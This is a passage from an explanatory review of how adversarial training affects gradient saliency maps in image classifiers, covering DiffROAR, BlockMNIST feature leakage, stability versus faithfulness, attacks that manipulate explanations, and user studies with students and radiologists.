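For the standard models, DiffROAR was positive on the house-number images for every k below 100%, about zero on the clothing images, and negative for both ResNets whenever the images kept less than about 40% of their values. The robust models had positive scores on all four datasets, for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training, and larger perturbation budgets raised the scores further.

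The difference also appeared in other architectures on CIFAR-10. With 20% of the values kept, standard training gave about −5 percentage points for a DenseNet, 2 for an Inception network and 1 for a VGG network. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 6/255 gave about 15 for each. Changing the retraining settings had little effect, and loss gradients gave the same pattern as logit gradients.

### What a positive DiffROAR means

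These results are good evidence that a robust model's gradient highlights pixels with more information about the class. They are weaker evidence that the robust model uses those pixels more, because the score depends on the model only through its saliency map.

Suppose an image has two pixels. The first matches the label 90% of the time and the second 99% of the time, but the network's logit depends only on the first. Its gradient map is (1, 0), which correctly describes the network. A new network trained on only the highlighted pixel reaches 90% accuracy, and one trained on only the other pixel reaches 99%. DiffROAR is the first accuracy minus the second, or −9 points. The score is negative because the original network relies on the less predictive pixel, and any map that described that network correctly would get the same score.

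The same problem can hide a real difference. In the harbour photographs, the date stamp and the hull both identify a boat. If a new network can identify boats equally well from either, a map that highlights only the stamp gets a DiffROAR of about zero, even if the original network ignores the hull. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their test is uninformative when features are redundant in this way, and that it assumes the new networks learn the same features as the original. They support this assumption with studies in which networks of the same architecture learned similar features, but those studies do not show that a standard and a robust network learn the same ones.

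Running the test without retraining would more directly measure which pixels the original model uses. When Shah and colleagues tried this, the ResNets again had negative scores after standard training and positive scores after robust training, but the fully connected networks had positive scores after both. They attributed the inconsistency to the images being unfamiliar to the models, and preferred retraining. Their concern is reasonable, especially when the images keep few pixels, but the standard fully connected networks may still have depended more on the pixels with large gradients.

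The gaps in the images may also contribute to the robust models' scores. When the test keeps half of the values, the top and bottom sets are complements, so both reveal the same shape. When it keeps only 10%, the top set of a robust model may trace the outline of the object, and a new network could recognise that outline without using the pixel values. Shah and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with random noise in place of zeros and saw no change, but noise stands out against a photograph almost as clearly as black does, so a network could still detect the outline.

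Blur is less of a problem for DiffROAR than for ROAR. If a smooth map is unrelated to the image, its highest and lowest regions are equally likely to cover the object, so its expected DiffROAR is zero. But a smooth map that follows the object would score well even if it didn't come from the network. Shah and colleagues compared their maps with random scores and with the maps of linear models, which are the same for every image. An object outline made without a classifier would have been a harder baseline to beat.

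### A digit and a patch without meaning

In a real photograph, nobody knows which pixels are needed to classify it. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the answer is known by design. Each image has two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, called the null block, contains the same pattern of lines in every image. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

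Standard and robust networks both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Blacking out the null block almost never changed the predicted class. Yet the standard networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. The result was the same for fully connected networks and a ResNet18, for other pairs of digits and for all ten digits.

Shah and colleagues suspected that gradients highlighted the null block because other images had a digit in that position. They tested this with a control dataset, BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit was always at the top. The gradients of standard networks trained on it highlighted the digit but not the null block. The null block still contained its pattern of lines, so the lines themselves had not caused the highlighting. The difference was that no training image had a digit in the lower block, which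 supports feature leakage as the explanation.

Other saliency methods showed the same leak as plain gradients. In standard networks, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, layer-wise relevance propagation and covering small patches all highlighted the null block. In the robust networks, only layer-wise relevance propagation on the ResNet18 still did.

### Why a standard network highlights every position

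A smaller dataset shows how this can happen. Each input has ten coordinates. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals +1 or −1, and this value is the label. The other nine are zero. The sum of the first five coordinates classifies every input correctly, but its gradient is 1 with respect to each of those five, so the map also highlights the four that are zero.

The sum is also easy to attack. Starting from (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.35 can lower all five coordinates by 0.35, which changes the score from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75. A more robust network disregards values between −0.35 and 0.35:

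$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i-0.35)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i-0.35)\Big]$$

| Network | Score before attack | Score after attack | Gradient before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | −0.75 | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) |
| With threshold | 0.65 | 0.30 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |

After the attack, the four empty coordinates are at −0.35 and still contribute nothing, while the first contributes 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. The threshold that blocks the attack also sets the gradient to zero at the empty positions. An ℓ2 attack of size 0.35 lowers the sum by only 0.35 × √5, or about 0.78, so the score stays positive even without a threshold.

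Computing the sum lets the positions share hidden units, which separates the classes by a wider margin for the same total size of weights and could lead standard training to favor it. Suppose each hidden unit has a weight vector of length 1. If a unit spreads its weight evenly over the five positions, each gets a weight of 1/√5, or about 0.45, and the unit responds to every input. If each unit puts all its weight on one position, only a fifth of the units respond to any given input, so the average response is 0.2.

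Shah and colleagues proved a more general version for networks with one hidden layer and infinitely many units. Their inputs consist of blocks of coordinates with a little noise, and the signal appears in one block chosen at random from the first half. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent on such a network, if it converges, reaches a classifier with the widest possible margin. They proved that at least one such classifier has a gradient that is equally large in every block where the signal can occur and zero in all other blocks. The theorem does not rule out other classifiers with the same margin and cleaner gradients, or cover deep networks.

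For robust training, they only conjecture that the best solution for ℓ∞ budgets close to 0.5 is a network with one pair of units per position and a threshold of 1/3. They prove that this network's gradient would highlight only the signal. The conjecture cannot be right with five positions. Under an attack of size 0.5, the signal would contribute 0.50 − 0.33 = 0.17 and each of the other four positions would contribute −0.17, so the network would give the wrong answer. A higher threshold fixes this without changing which position the map highlights. In their experiment, a wide network trained with a budget of 0.35 highlighted only the signal, which supports the basic idea but doesn't prove it.

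### Is the leak a mistake?

A standard BlockMNIST network may well respond to the beginnings of a digit in the null block, because half of its training images have a digit in that position and it has to recognise them. If it does, the highlighting correctly shows what the network is sensitive to.

The control dataset supports this reading. Networks trained with the digit always at the top were only about 55% accurate, barely better than guessing, when Shah and colleagues moved it to the bottom. They had not learned to recognise digits at the bottom, and their gradients there were dark. Networks that had learned to recognise digits in both positions had bright gradients in both. The gradients therefore accurately showed where each network could use a digit.

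A dark null block in a robust network's map does not mean that a digit placed there would have no effect. In the five-coordinate example, changing an empty coordinate from 0 to 1 raises the sum from 1 to 2 and the threshold network's score from 0.65 to 1.30. Both the summing network and the threshold network respond to the second signal, but only the summing network's gradient shows it. The threshold network's response is flat around zero, just as the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is flat above x = 1.

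Shah and colleagues accept that highlighting the null block seems natural in hindsight, but they consider it misleading for the usual purpose of a saliency map. Someone using the map to find out why the network answered "1" for this image would probably conclude that the pattern of lines was important. The robust network's map is more useful for that question.

Multiplying the gradient by the input fixes the map in the five-coordinate example because the empty coordinates are zero and drop out. It fails in BlockMNIST because the lines in the null block are not black. Integrated gradients still highlights those lines. Covering small patches also highlights them, which suggests that the leak does not come only from using infinitesimal changes. Blanking the null block rarely changed the predicted class, but it could still have changed the logit, and maps scaled for display do not show by how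 much.

Later papers often treat the leak as a fault in the network. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a model wrongly giving importance to irrelevant features to improve accuracy. Yang and colleagues again found the leak in a standard network, and their training method reduced it more than a gradient penalty did. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) found it in a network with 99.2% accuracy. A robust-training method called IG-SUM reduced the leak only slightly in that network and noticeably lowered accuracy, so not every kind of robust training removes the leak as completely as adversarial training did for Shah and colleagues.

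These papers confirm that saliency maps highlight the null block, but they don't show that the network's output depends on it. A method that makes the null block less salient may have removed a harmful dependence, or it may only have made the output less sensitive to small changes in the block. Distinguishing these possibilities would require changing the null block by different amounts and recording the logits.

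### Twelve networks on ImageNet

Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, compared standard and robust versions of five convolutional architectures on ImageNet, along with two ResNet50s trained on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images. They used nine saliency methods of three kinds:

- **Gradient methods:** the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP, which estimates each pixel's average contribution over many combinations of present and absent pixels.
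- **Activation methods:** GradCAM and the closely related CAM.
- **Perturbation methods:** four methods, including LIME and RISE, that hide or blur parts of the image and measure the effect on the output.

Most comparisons used 2,000 photographs that both versions of an architecture classified correctly. They excluded images in which the object's bounding box covered more than half the picture, because almost any map does well on those.

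They first measured whether the brightest pixel was inside the box, and how well a box drawn around the bright region matched the true one. Robust models did significantly better than standard models on both measures with the gradient methods, but the two did not differ significantly with the activation and perturbation methods.

If adversarial training had made the networks depend much more on the object, the perturbation maps, which are made by hiding parts of the image, should also have moved towards it. They did not, which suggests that the gradient became a better indicator of the object's location without a comparable change in what the networks used. The evidence is not conclusive, because perturbation maps are coarse and a box describes an object only crudely. Agreement with a box also measures alignment rather than faithfulness.

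For all three kinds of method, the robust models scored better than the standard models on the deletion test but worse on the insertion test. Nourelahi and colleagues attributed this to the robust models' lower confidence. On correctly classified images, the robust models gave the right class an average probability of 0.41 to 0.66, compared with 0.78 to 0.90 for the standard models.

The deletion and insertion tests both measure the area under a probability curve, so a less confident model gets a smaller area. The standard ResNet50 had an average confidence of 0.89 and the robust one 0.56. If removing pixels reduced both probabilities at the same relative rate, the robust model's area would be 37% smaller. A smaller area counts as better in the deletion test and worse in the insertion test, even if the two maps are equally good. Across the networks, average confidence and average deletion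 score had a rank correlation of 0.88. For one photograph of a pay phone, the CAM maps of a standard and a robust GoogLeNet looked much alike, yet the robust model's map scored better on deletion and the standard model's map scored better on insertion.

Nourelahi and colleagues therefore advise against using either test to compare models that differ in confidence. Dividing each curve by the probability for the complete image would remove the simplest part of the bias, but not differences in how the models react to unfamiliar images. The team did not run ROAR because of the computation it requires. Confidence would have affected ROAR less, since it measures the accuracy of newly trained networks.

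Their results also suggest that someone who only wants to know roughly where the evidence is may gain more from changing the saliency method than from retraining the model. Averaged over the five standard and five robust networks, the box drawn from the plain gradient matched the true one in 47% of images, compared with 62% for GradCAM and 57% for RISE. Changing the method also doesn't lower the model's accuracy, while the robust ResNet50 classified 56% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76% for the standard one.

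## Is a more stable map a more faithful one?

The gradient maps of robust models are much more stable than those of standard models. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) added random noise to 1,735 ImageNet photographs and compared the maps before and after. The average rank correlation between the two maps was about 36 times as high for robust models as for standard ones. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the standard models' average was below 0.03, which means the noise almost completely reshuffled their ranking of the pixels. Greater stability does not establish that a map is more faithful, because some causes of stability have nothing to do with the model.

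### Similar inputs, similar explanations

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that similar inputs should get similar explanations. An explanation that is valid around an image should stay roughly the same in its vicinity, and anyone who wants to use it to predict the model's response to nearby images needs it to. They measure instability by the largest change in the map φ relative to the change in the input:

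$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

For a photograph of a bull mastiff, they searched for the nearby image that maximised this ratio. The network assigned the correct breed almost the same probability in both images, 0.7308 and 0.7307, but their gradient maps were very different.

The argument assumes that if a model gives two similar images the same answer, it also reaches that answer in the same way. *ExSum* (2022) gives a counterexample, a decision tree that first splits inputs on one feature. Two inputs that differ only in that feature, with values of 2.99 and 3.01, go down different branches, where the tree may use entirely different features. Correct explanations for the two inputs must then differ too. Similarly, the output of the max(x₁, x₂) network described earlier depends on x₁ at (0.50, 0.49) and on x₂ at (0.50, 0.51).

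A map can also easily be stable without being faithful at all. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) note in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that the most stable explanation is a constant one, which they call vacuous.

Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, treat the conflict as an optimisation problem. For two images with gradients g₁ and g₂, a simple version of it is to choose the maps φ₁ and φ₂ that minimise

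$$\|\phi_1-g_1\|^2+\|\phi_2-g_2\|^2+\lambda\,\|\phi_1-\phi_2\|^2$$

The first two terms penalise departures from the gradients, and the third penalises differences between the maps. In the max network, the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). With λ = 0.5, the best maps are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). As λ grows, both maps approach (0.5, 0.5), which gives the wrong local slopes for both images. The maps can match both the gradients and each other only when the gradients are equal, as in a linear model.

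Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves doubt that a map should be stable when the model is not. They write that a map used for debugging a model should probably include the unstable influences. To learn about the thing being modelled, they would want a map even more stable than the model. That second aim is reasonable, but it is different from being faithful to the model.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that robust explanations should help uncover faithful ones, and that common themes should then appear across different methods. But agreement between methods is weak evidence of faithfulness if they share a bias. For example, two methods that both multiply by the image will both highlight its edges, whatever the model does.

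### Attacks that change the map and keep the answer

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for the perturbation that changes the saliency map most without changing the predicted label or moving any pixel value by more than a set amount. This attack needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so they used a smooth approximation of the ReLU during the search and then tested the perturbation on the original network.

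Deliberate changes of at most 8 brightness steps could move the highlighted area from a trailer truck to the cloud above it. Even after random changes of 8 steps, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average over 512 ImageNet photographs. But the random changes did not much alter the overall shape of the maps, so part of this instability is in the fine detail.

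Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new map in advance. For a target map t, they adjusted the altered image x′ to minimise

$$\|\phi(x')-t\|^2+\gamma\,\|z(x')-z(x)\|^2$$

where z is the network's output and γ sets how strongly the attack must preserve it. They gave a photograph of a dog the saliency map of a cat, and made another map spell out a sentence saying that it had been manipulated. The attack worked on six methods, including integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. In 100 trials per method on VGG-16, the predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was about 0.001.

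Their explanation is geometric. All images with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, moving a short distance along it turns the gradient by a large angle without changing the output. Suppose a model takes an image with two pixels and outputs its distance from a fixed point, so that the surfaces are circles. On a circle of radius 0.1, moving a distance of 0.157 covers a quarter of the circle and turns the gradient by 90 degrees, from (1, 0) to (0, 1). On a circle of radius 10, moving the same distance turns it by less than one degree. Dombrowski and colleagues proved in general that the gradient's direction changes by at most the largest curvature times the distance moved along the surface.

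The network has different slopes at the starting and final images, and the gradient is correct at both. Ghorbani and colleagues make the same point about their own attack. They say it does not show that the method is broken, because the map gives the network's true sensitivity both before and after the attack. This defence does not apply to guided backpropagation, whose maps are not gradients.

Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a saliency map to decide where to take a biopsy. The map can be exactly right about infinitesimal changes to the scan and still be useless for this purpose if an invisible change would move the highlighted area.

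Training a model to resist attacks on its predictions does not directly remove this problem. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction that most changes the map with the direction that most changes the score, and found that the two can be at right angles. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) connects the stability of explanations to a limit on how fast the model's output changes between nearby inputs. Such a limit is not enough to keep the plain gradient stable. For example, the slope of max(x₁, x₂) never exceeds 1, but its gradient jumps from one pixel to the other where x₁ = x₂.

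An attacker who controls the model can also produce misleading maps that are perfectly stable. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem that the attacker can freely choose the derivatives at right angles to the manifold of realistic images. In the earlier example, where both pixels of every realistic image are equal, adding 100(x₁ − x₂) to the output doesn't change the output for any realistic image. But it adds (100, −100) to every gradient, which makes any real variation between images too small to see.

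### A change that the model ignores completely

*The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) presents a case in which the demand for stability is much easier to defend. They added the same constant vector m to every image and changed the network's first-layer biases from b to b − w·m, which cancels the shift. The original and modified networks then have the same activations, outputs and gradients for every pair of corresponding images. On MNIST, they shifted the pixel values from [0, 1] to [−1, 0].

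The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks, but the gradient multiplied by the input did not. A linear model with weights (2, 1) shows why. For the image (0.5, 1), the products are (1, 1). Shifting the image by −1 gives (−0.5, 0), and the products become (−1, 0), although the model treats the image exactly as before. SmoothGrad had the same result as the method whose maps it averaged.

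Integrated gradients passed the test with a black image as the baseline and failed with a baseline of zeros. Zero means black in the first coding and white in the second, so the two maps made with the zero baseline measure contributions from different starting points. Kindermans and colleagues then made the black baseline fail too by adding a chequered pattern to every image, and the pattern showed up in the maps. They regard these failures as a sign of unreliability, but integrated gradients gives identical maps for any shift if the baseline moves by m along with the images. The fault lies in leaving the baseline unstated, and gradient times input has the same fault because its baseline is always zero.

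Passing this test is weak evidence of faithfulness. Guided backpropagation passes even though its maps hardly depend on the class, and a constant map would pass too.

### The curvature bound

Bhusal and colleagues derive the curvature bound mentioned earlier for a model with one layer. Let f(x) = H(w·x), where H is a smooth activation function, and write s = w·x and s′ = w·x′ for two nearby images. The gradient is H′(s)w, so the change in the map has length

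$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\|=|H'(s')-H'(s)|\;\|w\|$$

By the mean value theorem, the difference between the two slopes is at most the largest value of |H″| times |s′ − s|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |s′ − s| = |w·(x′ − x)| is at most ‖w‖‖x′ − x‖. Together these give

$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\|\;\le\;\sup|H''|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x'-x\|$$

The sigmoid, H(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), has a largest slope of 0.25 and a largest curvature of about 0.096. The table shows the bound for a step of length 0.1.

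| ‖w‖ | Greatest possible length of the map | Bound on its change | Bound as a share of that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.0096 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.96 | 38% |

Making the weights ten times larger raises the bound a hundredfold. The map can also change by almost as much as the bound allows. For example, with ‖w‖ = 10, a step along w from s = 0.82 to s = 1.82 changes the map by 0.92.

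However, every gradient of this model is a multiple of w, so its map can become brighter or dimmer, but the pattern can't change. After the usual scaling for display, all its maps look the same. The one-layer bound therefore doesn't cover the attacks, which move the bright area from one place to another. Moving it requires at least two hidden units with different weights. For deeper networks, the bound still holds if the largest curvature of the whole function replaces sup|H″|‖w‖², but that curvature is harder to determine from the weights.

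The same curvature determines how far the gradient can be trusted. If the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, then for any change δ to the image, Taylor's theorem gives

$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla f(x)|\;\le\;\tfrac12 L\,\|\delta\|^2$$

In the sigmoid example, the gradient's prediction for a step of 0.1 is wrong by at most 0.0005 when ‖w‖ = 1, and by at most 0.048 when ‖w‖ = 10. Stability and faithfulness are therefore linked, because an unmodified gradient that is stable throughout a neighbourhood also predicts the effect of changes within it. This link depends on the map being the true gradient, so it doesn't show that a constant map is faithful.

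### Smoothing the map or smoothing the model

Dombrowski and colleagues defend against their attack by computing the map on a smoother network. They replace each ReLU with the softplus function log(1 + e^{βs})/β, whose largest curvature is β/4. A low β, around 1, largely restored the original maps, and SmoothGrad had a similar effect. In both cases, the maps no longer exactly describe the network that makes the predictions, an objection Mehrpanah and colleagues also raise against GradCAM. This kind of stability has no natural limit, because adding more noise always tightens the bound that Agarwal and colleagues proved for SmoothGrad.

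Yeh and colleagues nevertheless found that moderate smoothing can improve both qualities. Their measure of unfaithfulness, called infidelity, tests how well a map predicts the effect of a change I to the image:

$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I\cdot\phi(x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

On MNIST, SmoothGrad reduced the plain gradient's infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84 and its sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23. Sensitivity is the largest change in the map within a small neighbourhood of the input. The gains elsewhere were less consistent. For the gradient multiplied by the image on CIFAR-10, SmoothGrad reduced infidelity from 15.99 to 13.94, but sensitivity stayed at 1.15.

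As with the rippling function x + 0.1 sin(50x), the better map depends on the size of the change. In the max network at (0.50, 0.49), if one pixel at a time changes by 0.1 in either direction, the gradient (1, 0) has about twice the average squared error of the smoothed map (0.5, 0.5). If the changes are 0.001, only the smoothed map has any error. Yeh and colleagues prove that for vanishingly small changes to single pixels, the map with the lowest infidelity is the gradient.

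Smoothing the model avoids this choice because the map remains the exact gradient of the network in use. Yeh and colleagues also tested this on MNIST, where adversarial training lowered the gradient's sensitivity from 2.32 to 0.21 and its infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36. They support the result with an upper bound on the adversarial loss. The bound includes penalties on the gradient and the curvature, but it can be high even when the loss is low, so the proof makes smooth gradients plausible without guaranteeing them.

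The infidelity figures also depend on the scale of the logits. Infidelity is a squared difference in outputs, so halving the logits, and the maps with them, cuts it to a quarter. If the robust network's output responded 2.6 times less strongly to the same input changes, that alone would explain the drop from 2.42 to 0.36. Some of the improvement may be real, but measuring how much would require dividing by the size of the output changes.

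### Measurements on three datasets

Bhusal and colleagues measured sparsity, both kinds of stability and faithfulness on the same networks. They trained one version of each network with standard training, one adversarially, and one adversarially with an added smoothing block. They averaged the results over 1,000 test images that all three versions classified correctly. The table gives their results for plain gradient maps. "Attacked" is accuracy under a PGD attack. ROS is relative output stability, and lower is better. The ROAD score is the average drop in the model's output as the highest-scoring pixels are replaced, so higher is better.

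| Data | Training | Accuracy | Attacked | Gini index | ROS | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Standard | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| | With smoothing | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| | With smoothing | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
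| Imagenette | Standard | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| | With smoothing | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and improved their input-side stability on all three datasets. But the ROAD score fell slightly on Fashion-MNIST, rose on CIFAR-10 and did not change on Imagenette. For integrated gradients, it fell from 0.32 to 0.31 on Fashion-MNIST and rose by 0.07 on the other two. More stable maps were not reliably more faithful, at least by this measure.

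Comparing ROAD scores between models is risky because if a network is sensitive to pixel replacement in general, its prediction will change sooner and it will get a higher score, even if its map is no better. Scoring randomly chosen pixels in each network would show how large this effect is, but the comparison doesn't include this baseline.

The Imagenette results are weak evidence about robustness, because the adversarially trained network got only 12.2% right under attack, and always guessing one of the ten classes would get about 10%. Its perturbation budget in training was 1/255, and each step of the training attack was twice that size, so the search could do little more than jump between extreme values. The weak training may also explain why the Gini index barely changed.

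### What the output-side score divides by

Bhusal and colleagues concluded from the ROS figures that adversarial training involves a trade-off, making maps sparser but less stable relative to the output. Integrated gradients showed the same pattern, with ROS rising from 4.25 to 4.48 on CIFAR-10. But ROS divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits, and robust training is meant to make the logits change less, which by itself raises ROS.

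For a model with a single input, the effect is easy to calculate. A small step h changes the gradient f′ by about f″h, which is a relative change of |f″h/f′|, and changes the logit by |f′h|. The ratio is

$$\mathrm{ROS}\approx\frac{|f''|}{(f')^2}$$

Suppose a standard model has f′ = 2 and f″ = 2, and a robust one has f′ = 0.5 and f″ = 0.25. The robust model's gradient changes less, both in absolute terms (0.25h against 2h) and relative to its size (0.5h against h), but its ROS is twice as high (1 against 0.5). So a robust model can have the more stable map by ordinary standards and still do worse on ROS.

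Whether this happened on CIFAR-10 depends on how much the logits moved, which the published figures do not show. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ROS, plots its logarithm, and the CIFAR-10 values are small enough that they are probably logarithms too. If each of the 3,072 derivatives changed by just 10%, the numerator alone would be 5.5. If the logarithms are natural, the increase from 2.33 to 2.55 means that the robust network's ratio is about 25% higher. Its map would still have changed less than the standard network's if its logits moved less than 80% as far. That seems likely, since Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju found that robust training mainly reduces the response to off-manifold noise, and random noise is almost entirely off-manifold.

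The numerator also puts robust models at a disadvantage. It divides the change at each pixel by that pixel's original score, so pixels with scores near zero can dominate. If a map goes from (1, 0.01) to (1, 0.02), the change is too small to see, but the numerator is 1 because the second score has doubled. If a map goes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.55), the numerator is only 0.14. Most scores in a sparse map are near zero, so the measure itself may produce some of the trade-off between sparsity and output-side stability.

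Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues look beyond the input because, they argue with good reason, a map should vary where the model's behaviour differs. They show a small network that gives nearby points the same label through quite different internal representations, so they also propose a version of the measure that divides by the change in those representations. Logits are a poorer guide to behaviour than the representations are. On the circles in the earlier example, the output stays exactly constant while the slopes change completely, so a correct gradient map would get a very poor ROS.

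Reporting the changes in the map and the logits separately would show which one is responsible for the ROS results. Until someone does this, those results are weak evidence that adversarial training makes maps less stable in a way that matters to users.

### Blurring inside the network

The smoothing block of Bhusal and colleagues is a small addition to the network itself. A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, each recording where in the image one filter responded. The block blurs each map A with a fixed 3-by-3 Gaussian filter G, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights, and adds the result to the originals:

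$$\mathrm{SmoothBlock}(A)=A+\mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(G(A)\big)$$

The block is meant to suppress sudden local fluctuations that would otherwise reach the gradient. The original feature maps also pass through unchanged, so the network can still use fine detail, and training could set the learned weights to zero, removing the blur's effect. Unlike SmoothGrad, the block changes the network's predictions as well as its saliency maps, so the plain gradient still describes the network that people use.

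The block further improved input-side stability, most clearly on Imagenette. Its effect on ROS was less convincing. On Fashion-MNIST it reversed more than half of the increase caused by adversarial training, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered the score only from 2.55 to 2.54. When Bhusal and colleagues moved the block from the first group of layers to the second or third, the CIFAR-10 score rose to 2.56 or 2.57, slightly worse than with no block. With the Gaussian filter in its usual place, ROS stayed above the standard network's on every dataset.

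Other filters gave mixed results. With a median filter on Fashion-MNIST, ROS for the plain gradient fell to 10.01, better than the standard network's 11.03. For integrated gradients, however, it rose to 11.94, worse than after adversarial training alone.

The largest gain in faithfulness was on Imagenette, where the ROAD score rose from 0.13 to 0.19. Song and colleagues had found that blurring finished maps usually improves their ROAD scores, so smoother gradients could account for some of this gain even if they are no better at identifying the important pixels. Bhusal and colleagues also did not test the block without adversarial training. Doing so on Imagenette, where the training gave almost no robustness, could have shown whether blurring alone is enough to make the maps stable.

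## Do people understand the maps of robust models better, or only prefer them?

Bhusal and colleagues also showed people maps from models trained in each of the three ways, and most people preferred the maps of robust models. Preference is easy to measure, because researchers only have to ask people how much they like a map or how much it makes them trust the model. Researchers can also measure a map's plausibility by asking experts whether it marks what they would point to themselves. Usefulness is harder to measure, because researchers have to test whether people who have seen the maps can predict what the model will do with a new image, or notice when its answer is wrong.

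For the harbour photographs, people would probably like a map that traces the hull. But if the model's answer depends on the date stamp, only a map that highlights the stamp would help them predict the model's answer for a boat photograph without one.

### What computer vision students preferred

The participants were 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each saw vanilla gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with three maps per image, one from each kind of training. The maps came in random order, and the students did not know which model had produced them. They rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): "The explanation provides sufficient information to understand the model's decision" and "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification". At the end they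 saw the three maps side by side and chose the most comprehensible.

| Training | Sufficiency | Trust | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Students clearly preferred the robust models, but their ratings were not high. A 3 is the middle of the scale, so adversarial training moved the average student from disagreeing with the statements to being neutral. Smoothing helped noticeably with sufficiency and in the final choice, but added only 0.06 points to trust.

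The reported significance tests overstate how certain these differences are. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the average ratings of 65 people cannot give a p-value below about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, but some reported values are near 10⁻⁴⁰, so the tests must have treated ratings by the same person as independent. The gap between standard and robust models is probably large enough to remain significant in a test that corrects for this.

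None of this shows that the students understood the robust models better, because they never had to predict an answer or find an error. A student could agree that a map was sufficient and still be wrong about what the model did. The students' comments suggest that they compared the maps with the images. They criticised the standard models' maps for "highlighting irrelevant pixels" and praised a smoothed map because it "better matches the object". They could see where the object was, but not which pixels the network had used. They might also have given good ratings to an outline from an edge detector, but the study did not include one.

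The trust ratings are harder to interpret. The students trusted the robust networks more than the standard ones, even though the robust networks made about twice as many mistakes on unaltered images. Trust helps only if people trust right answers more than wrong ones, and ratings averaged over images cannot show whether the students did. Lunk and colleagues found that a robust model's map looks clean even for a class that is not in the photograph, so a clean map can easily appear with a wrong label. If clean maps make people less suspicious, they will catch fewer mistakes than they would with noisy maps they ignore.

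### What radiologists recognised

In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) measured plausibility by having six radiologists rate loss-gradient maps for 100 chest X-rays, 100 knee MRI images and 100 CT images of lung tumours. The ratings ran from 0 (the bright spots have no relation to the disease) to 5 (the map points clearly to the disease).

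The researchers compared a standard network with two adversarially trained ones. One of these processed ordinary and attacked images through separate batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network. All other weights were shared.

| Images | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial, two sets of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
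| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The radiologists found the standard maps almost useless. The improvement did not come just from training on altered images, because one radiologist gave chest X-ray maps an average of 1.14 or 1.35 after training with random noise, depending on its strength, and 2.14 after adversarial training. The network with two sets of layers was also about as accurate as the standard one, so in this case the better maps did not require a less accurate model. (Its maps explain its diagnoses only if both come from the same set of layers, since switching sets changes the function that the network computes.)

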